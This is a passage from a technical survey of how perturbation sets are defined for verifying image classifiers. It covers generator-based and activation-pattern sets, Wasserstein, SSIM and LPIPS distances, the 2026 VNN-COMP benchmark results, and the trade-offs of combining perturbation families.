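The corresponding perturbation set contains every image whose features lead to a code in the chosen region. If the layers are piecewise linear, the set is a finite union of polytopes. But it depends on the classifier under test. Suppose fog badly distorts the features computed by the first part of a classifier. A foggy photograph might then get a code far outside the region. The perturbation set would exclude it, and the proof could succeed even though the classifier fails in fog.

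Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge this concern and reply that one can regard the first part and the invertible layer as another encoder. This is mathematically true, but a separate encoder would not share the classifier's faults. They also say they have not solved the problem of codes that leave out real variations or include unwanted images, and they measure how well a latent set captures the intended changes.

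### Sets defined by active neurons

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, also define sets through the classifier itself, but without a generator or an original image. They record which ReLUs are on (have positive output) for each training image of one class. A ReLU that is on for at least 99% of these images must be on, one that is on for at most 1% must be off, and the rest can be either. The set contains all images that meet these conditions.

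Each condition bounds a piecewise-linear function of the pixels, so the set is a finite union of polytopes. These sets also make verification easier, because a ReLU with a fixed state needs no binary variable.

Geng and colleagues wanted proofs to cover images that were unavailable when the verifier ran. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, likewise object that proofs around known inputs guarantee nothing for inputs far from them. Geng and colleagues measured the L∞ distance between every two MNIST images of the same digit. For each digit, even the smallest distance was well above 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. They therefore estimated that verified balls around the training images would cover 0% of test images. Larger balls would not solve this, because they soon include misclassified images. One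 misclassified image lay within 0.2 of a training image of a 1, closer than an ordinary test image of a 1 was.

By contrast, 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1 (84%) follow that digit's pattern, and no test image of another digit does. Geng and colleagues used Marabou to prove that the classifier labels every possible image with this pattern as a 1. For the other digits, 71% to 82% of the test images follow their own digit's pattern.

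The results depend heavily on the 99% threshold. At 100%, 1,124 of the test 1s follow the pattern, but for any two digits there are images that follow both patterns. At 90%, only 126 of the test 1s follow the pattern.

They also intersected these patterns with L∞ balls. From the 2021 competition, they took seven CIFAR-10 images whose balls contained known counterexamples. At a radius of 0.12 and a threshold of 90%, they could verify three of the seven, each against only one wrong label.

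An activation pattern has several problems as a set of similar images. It can include two people's handwritten 1s, which may look quite different, so at best it groups images in which the same object is still recognisable. Nobody has checked what else the set contains, and images that don't look like anything may activate the same neurons. The set also changes with every classifier, so it cannot serve as a common test. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) makes a related criticism, contrasting activation patterns with requirements that carry over to other networks and that people can check against their knowledge of the subject.

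### Does the generator match the world?

A proof for a learned set covers only the images that the generator produces, which may differ from those that a camera records or that people consider similar. A worse generator can therefore lead to more successful proofs. In the extreme case, the decoder ignores the latent code and always returns the original image, so the perturbation set contains only that image and every classifier that labels it correctly passes.

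Wu and colleagues accept that their guarantee is only as good as the generator, but reply that a counterexample is useful whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. Someone can look at it and decide whether the classifier failed on a realistic picture or the generator produced an unrealistic one, then improve the classifier or generator accordingly. They want people to do this check routinely, and compare it to how verification teams in industry keep revising their requirements with the product teams.

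This reply works for images that are wrongly included in the set, but not for images that are wrongly left out. If the generator cannot produce wet snow on a lens, no counterexample will contain it, and the proof will look just as good. Wong and Kolter's test on held-out pairs does address missing images, since it measures how close the set comes to real changed pictures. But it averages over pictures of the same kind as the training data, so it doesn't establish how close the set comes to the pictures it matches worst, or to weather that nobody photographed.

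Even a small error leaves the real picture near the set but outside it. With a proven limit on the error at each pixel, the verifier could widen the set to include the picture, as with the network that imitates the wildfire sensor's blur. For a change without a formula, however, such a limit can only be an estimate.

Better generators would make the images more realistic but the proofs harder. A diffusion model, for example, produces one image by running a large network many times, and an exact encoding would need a copy of the network for each run. By contrast, the decoders that Wu and colleagues verified for MNIST had a single hidden layer of 200 or 400 units.

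## Can a better distance than a pixel norm define the set?

A perturbation set defined by a distance contains every image within a chosen limit of the original, including realistic images that a generator might never produce. As an earlier section explained, every finite union of polytopes is such a set for some piecewise-linear distance. The difficulty is finding a distance that matches people's judgements and that a solver can handle.

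### Moving brightness between pixels

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to rearrange the brightness of one image into another. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed it as a replacement for pixel norms. They scale each image so that its pixel values add up to 1, and measure work as the amount of brightness moved times the distance in pixels. Shifting a single white dot by one pixel takes 1 unit of work, while spreading its brightness evenly over a row of 28 pixels takes 7 if the dot starts in the middle.

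A transport plan lists the amount Π*ᵢⱼ* that moves from each pixel *i* to each pixel *j*, at a cost of *Cᵢⱼ* per unit. An image *x′* lies in the ball of radius ε around *x* if some plan satisfies

$$\Pi_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_j \Pi_{ij}=x_i,\qquad \sum_i \Pi_{ij}=x'_j,\qquad \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,\Pi_{ij}\le\varepsilon.$$

The original image and the costs are constants, so all these constraints are linear in the plan and the new pixels. The Wasserstein ball is therefore a single polytope with a lifted description, and a MILP can encode it exactly without adding binary variables.

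However, the description is long, because a picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 × 784 = 614,656 possible moves, each with its own variable. Wong and colleagues reduce this to 17,956 variables by letting brightness move only within a 5 by 5 window around each pixel. This gives an inner approximation, because it excludes images that need longer moves. Another option is to measure distance in horizontal and vertical steps instead of along a straight line. Any long move is then a chain of steps between neighbouring pixels, so 3,024 variables describe the whole ball.

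Sen and colleagues rejected a version of this distance that compares only histograms and ignores position. Their result doesn't apply here, because this version depends on how far brightness moves across the image. But it requires total brightness to stay fixed, so a copy with every pixel 10% brighter lies outside the ball at any radius. Rescaling both images to the same total brightness first is no better, because an image then has distance zero from a copy of itself at any brightness.

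The Wasserstein ball also treats a small shift of the whole picture like a large change to part of it. For example, if a handwritten 1 is a column of 20 white pixels, shifting it sideways by one pixel gives an image at a Wasserstein distance of exactly 1. Dimming the top eight pixels to half and using their lost brightness for a white bar, four pixels long, to the left of the top gives an image at a distance of only about 0.87, and most people would probably read it as a 7. Any Wasserstein ball around the 1 that contains the shifted copy therefore also contains the 7. The 5 by 5 window excludes this bar but still allows one that is two pixels long.

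Wong and colleagues mostly used smaller radii for photographs. At a radius of 0.1, which is enough to move 10% of the brightness by one pixel, their attack cut the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier from 94.7% to 3%. Training against the attack raised accuracy under attack to 76%. That figure is probably too high, because *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that the attack's altered images stop well inside the ball, so the attack is much weaker than the ball allows.

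Proofs of robustness are harder to obtain than attacks, because many verifiers rely on interval bounds. On a digit with as much brightness as 100 white pixels, moving one pixel's worth of brightness by five pixels gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.05. Within that radius, nearly every pixel on or near the digit could be black or white on its own. The limit on total movement prevents them from all changing at once, but interval bounds treat each pixel separately and ignore that limit. Wong and colleagues call such bounds vacuous and conclude that proofs for Wasserstein balls need new techniques.

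A MILP does keep the transport budget as a constraint. A solver can bound a first-layer neuron's input by maximising it over all transport plans within that budget, which is an ordinary linear program. This gives the tightest possible bounds for that layer, but solving a program with thousands of variables for each neuron takes far longer than computing intervals.

### A similarity index with a round ball

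Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, use the structural similarity index (SSIM) to limit attacks and write it as a product of two factors:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')=\frac{2\mu\mu'+C_1}{\mu^2+\mu'^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(x,x')+C_2}{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+C_2}.$$

Here μ and μ′ are the mean pixel values of the two images, σ and σ′ are their standard deviations, and cov is the covariance, which is large when the same pixels are bright in both. The constants are 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values from 0 to 1. Identical images score 1. The corresponding perturbation set contains all images that score at least a threshold ζ.

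Suppose that each factor has to reach the threshold separately. The left factor then restricts the mean of the altered image to an interval, which takes only two linear inequalities. The right factor gives a curved set. Let *u* be the original minus its mean, *v* the altered image minus its mean, and *n* the number of pixels. Multiplying out the fraction and completing the square gives

$$\Big\|v-\frac{u}{\zeta}\Big\|_2^2\;\le\;\frac{1-\zeta^2}{\zeta^2}\,\|u\|_2^2+\frac{1-\zeta}{\zeta}\,nC_2.$$

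This is an L2 ball centred on a higher-contrast copy of the original. For ζ = 0.8, the centre has 25% more contrast than the original and the radius is about 75% of the length of *u*, so the ball contains copies with between half and twice the original contrast. The ball allows much more noise on a high-contrast picture than on a nearly uniform one, which seems sensible because noise is easier to see on a plain background.

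The folded polytope of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski can enclose this round ball closely. Neither factor can exceed 1, so both must be at least ζ if their product is, and the polytope therefore also encloses the set that the full product defines. However, SSIM usually averages the scores of many small windows. Many good windows can then offset a few badly damaged ones, and the resulting set need not be convex.

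Hameed and György give an example that favours SSIM over norms. Two attacks altered the same handwritten 3 by almost the same amount in the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. One result was nearly unrecognisable and had an SSIM of 0.39 with the original, while the other was still easy to read and had an SSIM of 0.58. But SSIM handles movement badly. Compare the row (0, 1, 0, 0), a white line on black, with a copy in which the line has moved one pixel to the right. Their SSIM is −0.33, while a uniform grey row with the same mean scores 0.005 against the original. An SSIM ball around the original that includes the shifted line therefore includes the grey row too. Computing SSIM over local windows would not help if the line stays within them.

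Sen and colleagues had already found that SSIM doesn't accurately predict when noise or whole-image changes become visible, so their findings on these changes don't support using it to define the set.

### Comparing network features

Networks trained to classify photographs compute features such as edges, textures and parts of objects along the way. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) measures how much these features differ between two images. At each position in a layer, the network produces a list of numbers, one per channel. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, so that only the relative strengths of the features count. It then divides the numbers in layer *l* by the square root of the layer's width times its height, *wₗhₗ*, so that large layers don't dominate, and joins the layers into one long vector φ. The distance is

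$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2.$$

The original version of LPIPS also weights the channels to fit human judgements. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi leave these weights out. They define the neural perceptual threat model, which allows every image within a given LPIPS distance of the original. They intend it to approximate the set of changes that people can't see.

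To test this, they showed online participants a photograph and an altered copy for one second each, with a quarter-second blank screen in between. Participants said whether the two images were the same or different. The copies came from five existing types of attack (L∞ noise, L2 noise, changes to compressed JPEG data, small warps and recolouring) and from two new attacks limited by LPIPS distance. They used each attack at three strengths and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs.

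For AlexNet, an early image classifier, an attack's average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of image pairs that people called different. LPIPS therefore puts very different kinds of change on roughly the same scale, unlike the pixel norms in the study by Sen and colleagues. But the correlation compares averages for whole attacks, so LPIPS could still be inaccurate for many individual pairs. Participants also saw each picture only briefly, and they might have noticed more changes with a longer look.

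Training with this threat model improved robustness to unseen attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues trained classifiers against attacks within an LPIPS limit, then tested them on the five existing attacks, which they had not used in training. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs from 100 classes, their best classifier resisted all five attacks on 32.5% of the images, compared with 12.3% for a classifier trained against L2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained against L∞ attacks.

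Attacks within the full LPIPS ball were much harder for classifiers to withstand. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, the stronger of the two new attacks cut even the most robust classifier's accuracy to 9.8%. A complete verifier could therefore certify that classifier on at most 9.8% of the test images at this radius.

### A feature distance that fits the format

The LPIPS ball isn't a finite union of polytopes, for two reasons. It uses straight-line distance between features, and it divides the features by a length that changes with the image. A designer can remove both obstacles by leaving out the scaling and using the L1 or L∞ distance between features. With L∞, the condition is

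$$-\varepsilon\le\phi_i(x')-\phi_i(x)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every feature } i.$$

Convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling are piecewise linear, and φ(*x*) is constant because the original image *x* is fixed. The valid images that meet these conditions therefore form a finite union of polytopes, by the earlier rule on thresholds. The same holds for the L1 distance, using the lifted description of the L1 ball for the features.

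Suppose the only feature of the two-pixel image (0.2, 0.8) is the contrast between its pixels, |*x*₁ − *x*₂|, which a network can compute as the sum of two ReLUs. The contrast is 0.6, so a feature ball of radius 0.1 contains all images with a contrast between 0.5 and 0.7. These images form two separate bands, one around the original and one around its mirror image (0.8, 0.2). The uniform grey between them is not in the set. The ball also allows both pixels to brighten or darken together until one reaches its limit, which a small pixel-norm ball would not allow.

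Leaving out the scaling probably changes how well the distance matches people's judgements, and the correlation of 0.94 does not apply to the unscaled version. A compromise is to divide each list of features by the norm of that list for the original image. That norm is a constant, so the distance stays piecewise linear, and strong features still can't dominate weak ones. This version would need its own test with people.

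### What does a second network cost?

A MILP that uses a feature distance has to encode the feature network as well as the classifier. AlexNet has roughly 650,000 neurons for images of the usual size, six times as many as the largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified.

If the distance compares every layer, many of AlexNet's ReLUs need no binary variable. Suppose the radius is 0.1 and a feature equals 0.5 for the original image. That feature is at least 0.4 for every image in the ball, so its ReLU must be on. But if the feature is 0 for the original, its ReLU may stay off or output up to 0.1, and it needs a binary variable unless other bounds show whether it is on or off. If half of AlexNet's ReLUs are off for a typical photograph, up to 325,000 of them are undecided. Even if better bounds decided 90% of these, more than 30,000 would remain, compared with about 121 binary variables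 per image for the MNIST network in the first section.

A much smaller feature network would be more practical, and one might work, because Laidlaw and colleagues found that even an untrained network's features matched people's judgements better than the L2 distance did. A network with 1,000 ReLUs, half of them off, would add at most about 500 binary variables.

The classifier can also supply the features. Laidlaw and colleagues call this a self-bounded distance, and the ImageNet-100 classifier that resisted all five attacks on 32.5% of the images was trained with one. The MILP then contains only one network, and the limits on its features fix many ReLUs, which makes verification easier. But the set now depends on the classifier under test, as the latent sets of Hanspal and Lomuscio do. If the classifier computes nearly the same features for a cat and a dog, for example, the ball around one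 image would contain the other.

### Writing out the pieces

A feature ball is a preimage, the set of all inputs that a network maps into a given set of outputs. A MILP describes this set without listing its polytopes. A list would help with inspecting the set, or with using verifiers that accept only one polytope at a time, but computing the exact list takes time exponential in the number of neurons.

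*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) computes an approximate list. The method starts with a box of inputs and replaces each ReLU with straight lines, as linear-relaxation verifiers do. This gives a linear lower bound for each output condition. Inputs that satisfy all the lower bounds also satisfy the true conditions, so they form a polytope inside the preimage. If the polytope misses too much of the preimage, the method splits the box along an input or at the point where a ReLU switches on, then repeats the process in each part. It always splits the part where it estimates the most volume is missing.

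For nine small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the exact preimages consisted of 131 polytopes on average and took over 6,000 seconds to compute. Zhang and colleagues covered about 91% of the preimages' volume with 12 polytopes in 11 seconds. They also approximated the set of correctly classified images around an MNIST digit, for a network with six layers of 100 neurons. At an L∞ radius of 0.07, 247 polytopes covered 75% of this set, but at 0.09, 733 polytopes covered only 16.5%.

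These are inner approximations, but Zhang and colleagues note that replacing the lower bounds with upper bounds would give an outer approximation. The number of pieces rises steeply, which suggests that listing all the pieces of a feature ball is realistic only for small networks or within a small region of pixel space.

### Fooling the distance

Faint noise can fool a feature network, just as it can fool a classifier, so that the distance computed from its features is large even for two nearly identical pictures. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for changes of at most 0.05 per pixel that maximise the LPIPS distance. For nearly all of their ImageNet-100 pictures, they raised this distance above 0.5, where they expect people to see a difference.

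They describe changes of 0.05 as nearly imperceptible, which is doubtful because 0.05 is about 13 steps of 1/255, and participants in the study by Redgrave and Czajka often noticed changes of 8 steps. The next experiment used smaller changes.

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used 12,227 sets of three image patches, a reference and two distorted versions. Everyone asked about a set had picked the same version as closer to the reference. They then altered that version slightly to make a measure rank it as farther. One attack changed every pixel by up to about 4/255, and another changed a single pixel by any amount. They checked by eye that the changes were hard to see. The last two columns of the table show how often each attack reversed a ranking that had matched people's choice. WaDIQaM and DISTS are two other network-based measures, and VGG is another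 image classifier.

| Measure | Matched people before the attack | Reversed by small changes to all pixels | Reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM | 83.3% | nearly 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS matches people best on ordinary distortions but is among the easiest measures to fool. Results for DISTS suggest that a measure can match people well without being so easy to fool, at least by small changes to all pixels. An attacker may not need to know which measure is in use, because small warps that Ghildyal and Liu designed against LPIPS also reversed between 2% and 31% of the rankings by other measures.

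Such altered images can fall outside the ball even though they look the same, so a proof doesn't cover them. A radius large enough to include them may also include completely different pictures. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) attacked DreamSim, a newer distance that combines features from three large networks. Under DreamSim, the slightly altered copies were as far from their originals as photographs of unrelated subjects are.

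### Training a sturdier distance

R-LPIPS counters these attacks by refitting the channel weights of LPIPS on images with added adversarial noise, so that the distance still has to match human choices under attack. For distortions produced by neural networks, LPIPS matched human choices 83.5% of the time without an attack and 68.4% under an L∞ attack of 8/255 on one of the two distorted images. R-LPIPS matched them 83.0% and 74.8% of the time. It is therefore almost as accurate as LPIPS without an attack and harder to fool with this one, but the test doesn't show how well it resists other kinds of attack.

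The same experiments cast doubt on classifiers trained with ordinary LPIPS. The CIFAR-10 classifiers of Laidlaw and colleagues had 0% to 4.3% accuracy against attacks limited by R-LPIPS, compared with 2.1% to 26.6% against attacks limited by LPIPS. Both limits were 0.5, but R-LPIPS gives much smaller values for the same noise, so its limit may allow larger changes. This may partly explain the lower accuracy.

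LipSim goes further and offers a proof. Its feature network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so changing the image by some L2 distance changes the features by at most the same distance. Ghazanfari and colleagues train this network to imitate DreamSim's features, scale its output *f* to length 1 and measure the angle between two outputs. For vectors of length 1, the resulting distance is half the squared distance between them, so

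$$d(x,x+\delta)=\tfrac12\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2^2\le\tfrac12\,\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

A LipSim ball of radius 0.02, for example, contains every image within an L2 distance of 0.2 from the original, so adding faint noise of that size to the original cannot produce an image outside the set, whatever the noise's pattern.

In tests that asked which of two pictures was closer to a third, DreamSim agreed with people 96.2% of the time and LipSim 85.6%. After an attack with an L2 norm of 0.5 on the third picture, DreamSim fell to 46.3%, while LipSim stayed at 82.9%. The most robust version of LipSim provably kept the right answer in only 66.4% of cases at an L2 norm of 0.14 and 23.5% at 0.42.

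LipSim also fits the polytope format better than DreamSim does. DreamSim's networks are transformers, which multiply quantities that they compute from the image, so its ball is curved in complicated ways. LipSim's layers are piecewise linear up to the final scaling. Let *h*(*x′*) be the features before that scaling. For a radius ε below 1, the ball then contains the images with

$$f(x)\cdot h(x')\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,\|h(x')\|_2.$$

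In feature space, this is a round cone, the shape that Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed their folded polytopes to approximate. Replacing the cone with one of these polytopes gives a finite union of polytopes in pixel space. But the feature network has 27 layers, so a MILP would again contain a very large second network.

The guarantee is also one-sided. It limits the LipSim distance between two images that differ by faint noise, but not how different two images can look when their LipSim distance is small. A network that gave every image the same features would satisfy the Lipschitz condition, and its ball would contain every valid image. To exclude dissimilar images, the distance must rise whenever people see a clear difference, and a Lipschitz constant cannot ensure that.

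## What do today's verifiers prove, and does it reach similar images outside the set?

Most of the researchers in the earlier sections tested one method on networks they chose themselves. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs all the verifiers on the same queries, so its benchmarks give a better idea of which perturbation sets verifiers handle in practice.

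### The sets in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues list 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition, ranging from aircraft collision avoidance to power grids. The table shows how the winner, α,β-CROWN, did on twelve that involve images. A verifier settles a query if it finds a proof or a counterexample within the time limit. The free inputs are the numbers that can vary within the set.

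| Benchmark | Perturbation set | Free inputs | Queries | Proofs | Counter-examples | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | L∞ ball, 1/255 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞ ball | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Tiny ImageNet | L∞ ball | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| Challenging Certified Training | L∞ ball, 1/255 to 8/255 | 3,072 or more | 60 | 27 | 11 | 63.3% |
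| VGGNet16, ImageNet | L∞ changes to some or all pixels | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Traffic signs | L∞ ball, 1 to 15 grey levels | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| CORA (digits and photographs) | Set around a test image | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 25 | 127 | 84.4% |
| YOLO (object detection) | Bounded pixel changes | up to 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 91.7% |
| MetaRoom | Pixel box around a camera movement | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 99% |
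| Distribution shift | Generated sheared digits | 8 | 72 | 64 | 8 | 100% |
| cGAN | Generated road scenes | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 95.2% |
| LinearizeNN | Generated taxiway scenes | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 100% |

Most of these sets are L∞ balls. Lighting changes appear only indirectly, through the Relusplitter benchmark, which rewrites networks to make old queries harder. Some of those queries come from the earlier bias-field benchmark. Blurred or rotated pictures, Wasserstein balls and feature distances do not appear in any of the descriptions.

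The designers chose the queries to be hard, so the share of settled queries doesn't measure the share of images on which a network is robust. For the vision transformers, they removed images if an attack found an adversarial example or a fast method already gave a proof. These transformers are small, with about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly. The radius is also the smallest that matters for stored images. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 queries unsettled after 100 seconds each.

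Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. This is weak evidence because the designers removed nearly all known counterexamples from the benchmark, so a wrong proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT was also penalized for ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks, including seven on the sheared digits.

Figures for whole test sets are more informative. For the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with methods that make proofs easier, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The better of his two CIFAR-10 networks for a radius of 8/255 was provably robust on 35.49% of the images and classified 57.19% of the unperturbed images correctly. At 2/255 the figures were 66.04% and 83.54%. The record classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues was right on 73.71% of images at 8/255, but that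 figure was measured with attacks rather than proved.

Larger networks can be more robust yet harder to verify. At 2/255, a wider version of the same network classified more unaltered images correctly (85.37%), but α,β-CROWN certified fewer (60.28%) and ran out of time on 14.33%. If all the unresolved queries had ended in proofs, the certified share would have been 74.61% for the wider network and 72.62% for the narrower one.

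### One movement, thousands of free inputs

The MetaRoom benchmark uses a dense cloud of measured points to compute what a robot's camera would see as it moves forward or turns in a room. The movements are about 0.01 millimetres and the turns about 0.00025 degrees. If the camera's view is 60 degrees wide, each of the picture's 56 columns covers about one degree, so a horizontal turn of this size moves the scene by roughly a four-thousandth of a pixel.

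Each camera movement has a single parameter, but the designers give the verifier a box with 5,376 free inputs, defined by the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement. As with rotated digits, such a box soon fills with pictures that no movement produces, which is probably why the movements are so small. The 93 proofs therefore cover changes that nobody could see, although large camera movements can also leave the object easy to recognise.

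The distribution-shift benchmark keeps its parameters and uses sheared digits from the generator of Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, described in an earlier section. The competition lists 792 inputs, but 784 appear to be the fixed pixels of the original digit, which leaves eight latent numbers to vary. Six verifiers settled all 72 queries, and SuperSimple, a minimal program that Kaulen entered as a baseline, settled 61. On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple found counterexamples but no proofs, partly because the designers had removed the images that its basic method can verify.

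Having few free inputs helps because it makes input splitting practical. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier that can divide a query among several processors. By default, it splits the input ranges if there are at most ten inputs, and otherwise splits on the pieces of the network's piecewise-linear functions, such as whether a ReLU is on or off.

Whether a verifier can prove a query depends on the number of inputs that can change, the size of the perturbation set, and how the benchmark's designers chose the queries. Some VGGNet16 queries let all 150,528 input values change, and α,β-CROWN still proved every query in that benchmark.

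### A file format for more than boxes

The competition's file format, VNN-LIB, is part of the reason for all these boxes. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 1.0 could not express properties with linear arithmetic constraints, which limit weighted sums of several variables, but version 2.0, released in 2026, can. However, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), who define the new version in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, write that it has the same arithmetic operations as the old one. The two accounts may differ because version 1.0 had no formal grammar. Each team wrote its own program to read the files, so a constraint that one verifier accepted might fail in another.

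The tilted rectangle from an earlier section illustrates why such constraints matter. It contained versions of the two-pixel image (0.2, 0.8) whose shared brightness could change more than their contrast. In pixel values, the rectangle is

$$0.8\le x_1+x_2\le 1.2,\qquad -0.7\le x_1-x_2\le -0.5.$$

A format that only limits each pixel separately cannot express these inequalities. The smallest box around the rectangle lets *x*₁ range from 0.05 to 0.35 and *x*₂ from 0.65 to 0.95, which includes the image (0.35, 0.65), with half the original's contrast. Designers could avoid this by placing an extra layer before the network, as Brückner and Lomuscio did for blur. LinearizeNN similarly handles a condition linking inputs to outputs by adding connections that copy the inputs to the output, followed by a linear layer.

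Version 2.0 also lets one query refer to several networks and to values inside them. A designer could declare a classifier and a feature network, require both to receive the same image, and limit how far each feature moves from its value for the original image. This would describe the L∞ feature ball of the previous section. For a learned set, the designer could declare the generator separately and require its output to equal the classifier's input. Until now, designers have had to merge such networks into one file. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier then checks a different file from the ones people run.

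Lifted descriptions are slightly awkward in the new format because every variable must belong to a declared network. The extra variables of an L1 ball, for example, would have to be inputs to an auxiliary network.

Every benchmark in the table also came in the old format, so none of these sets depended on the new features. Most verifiers could read version 2.0 but used the old files when they encountered a construct they did not support. The format never strictly limited people who worked with a verifier directly. For example, Marabou's programming interface accepts arbitrary linear constraints, and Marabou can pass a piecewise-linear query to a MILP solver.

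Since 2026, the competition's organisers have also required counterexamples to satisfy the set's stated limits exactly. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the set, so one verifier could correctly prove robustness on the stated set while another received credit for a counterexample just beyond it. Rounding inside the network remains a problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round at nearly every step.

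### The case for norm balls

Norm balls are useful as a standard because an image, a norm and a radius define the set completely, with no generator to train or photographs to collect. This makes results from different laboratories comparable. For example, anyone can check another network on the same CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 and compare the result with Kaulen's 35.49%. By contrast, a learned set changes whenever someone retrains the generator, and a self-bounded feature distance changes with every classifier.

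The strongest reason to verify a small ball is that it sets a minimum standard for robustness. If a classifier changes its answer when each colour value moves by one step out of 255, few people would trust it in fog or at an unusual angle. Borji, a critic of norm balls, suggests that they fascinate researchers because it feels wrong for a model to make a clear mistake when the scene has hardly changed. Another reason is that if every image in the ball is similar to the original, any counterexample in it is a real failure.

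This argument only works for small balls, because larger ones can include images of other objects. Failing this minimum requirement is enough to reject a classifier, but passing it is little evidence of how the classifier handles larger changes.

Gilmer and colleagues question the standard on security grounds. They argue that most papers on defences study "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern", and that anyone who restricts an attacker for the sake of security should name at least one realistic attack that fits the restriction. They don't object to norms as such. They accept earlier work on spam detection that limits how many features an attacker can change, because it gives a realistic reason for that limit.

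Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they can submit. Some attackers receive an image and must hide their changes to it. Others, like the person streaming the boxing match in the earlier example, also start from a given image but only have to preserve its content.

The remaining attackers do not start from a given image. They can submit anything that looks genuine, anything with the right content (such as a picture of any cat), or anything at all. Proofs about perturbation sets offer little protection against them, even if each set contains exactly the images that people find similar to its original, because an attacker can take a new photograph that lies in none of the sets.

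Their criticism applies only to defences that claim to improve security, so it doesn't undermine the argument for small balls as a minimum. Borji objects more broadly, because he thinks the limit on perturbations has kept researchers working on a class of models that may be unable to solve the problem. He wants a wider requirement because it would be harder to meet and would rule out more models, though he presents this as a personal opinion.

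### Does robustness carry over to other sets?

A proof for one set also covers every set inside it. For example, haze at level ε changes no colour value by more than ε, and a sideways shift by a fraction *t* of a pixel changes none by more than *t*, so an L∞ proof at 8/255 covers haze up to a level of about 0.03 and shifts of up to about 0.03 of a pixel. These changes are small compared with the haze levels above 0.2 that the traffic-sign networks of Paterson and colleagues often withstood, and the two-pixel shifts that geometric verifiers have handled.

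A network may still be robust outside the verified set because of what it learned in training, but only a test or another proof can establish this. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers by searching for rotations of up to 30 degrees, combined with shifts of about a tenth of the picture, that would make them fail. These changes fooled ordinary classifiers on many images, and training against L∞ noise gave little or no protection.

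Robustness to one perturbation set carries over better to some sets than to others. In Wong and Kolter's experiment, for example, training against L∞ noise helped with snow, fog and blur, perhaps because many of those corruptions change pixels in place, as noise does.

A certificate can even be misleading outside the verified set. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) found images beyond the certified radius that look much like the original but receive certificates for a wrong label.

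### Combining several families

If robustness to noise does not protect against rotation, one can verify both. Proving robustness on each set also proves it on their union, so the verifier needs no new technique. But an image counts as verified only if both proofs succeed. If 60% of images are verified for each set, the share verified for both could be between 20% and 60%.

A single network may be unable to do well on every set. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves this for some pairs of sets in a simple statistical model. As a simplified example of the conflict, suppose each picture has one strong pixel, white for label A and black for label B, and 100 weak pixels that are on average 0.1 brighter for label A than for label B.

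An L∞ change of 0.1 can make all the weak pixels of an A look like those of a B while barely affecting the strong one. An L1 change of size 1 can turn the strong pixel of a B white without changing the weak ones. Both attacks produce almost the same picture, with a white strong pixel and weak pixels typical of B. The correct label is A after the first attack and B after the second, so no classifier can reliably resist both.

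Tramèr and Boneh also found trade-offs in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. No network they trained against several kinds of attack was as robust to each kind as a network trained against that kind alone.

Training methods don't always conflict when combined. Combining them helped Balunović and colleagues verify more shifted digits, although the number of proofs a verifier can find is not the same as the network's robustness.

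A union of families also leaves out images that combine several changes. A picture that is both blurred and rotated is in neither the blurred set nor the rotated set. Twelve kinds of change can occur alone or together in 4,095 ways, even if their order doesn't matter.

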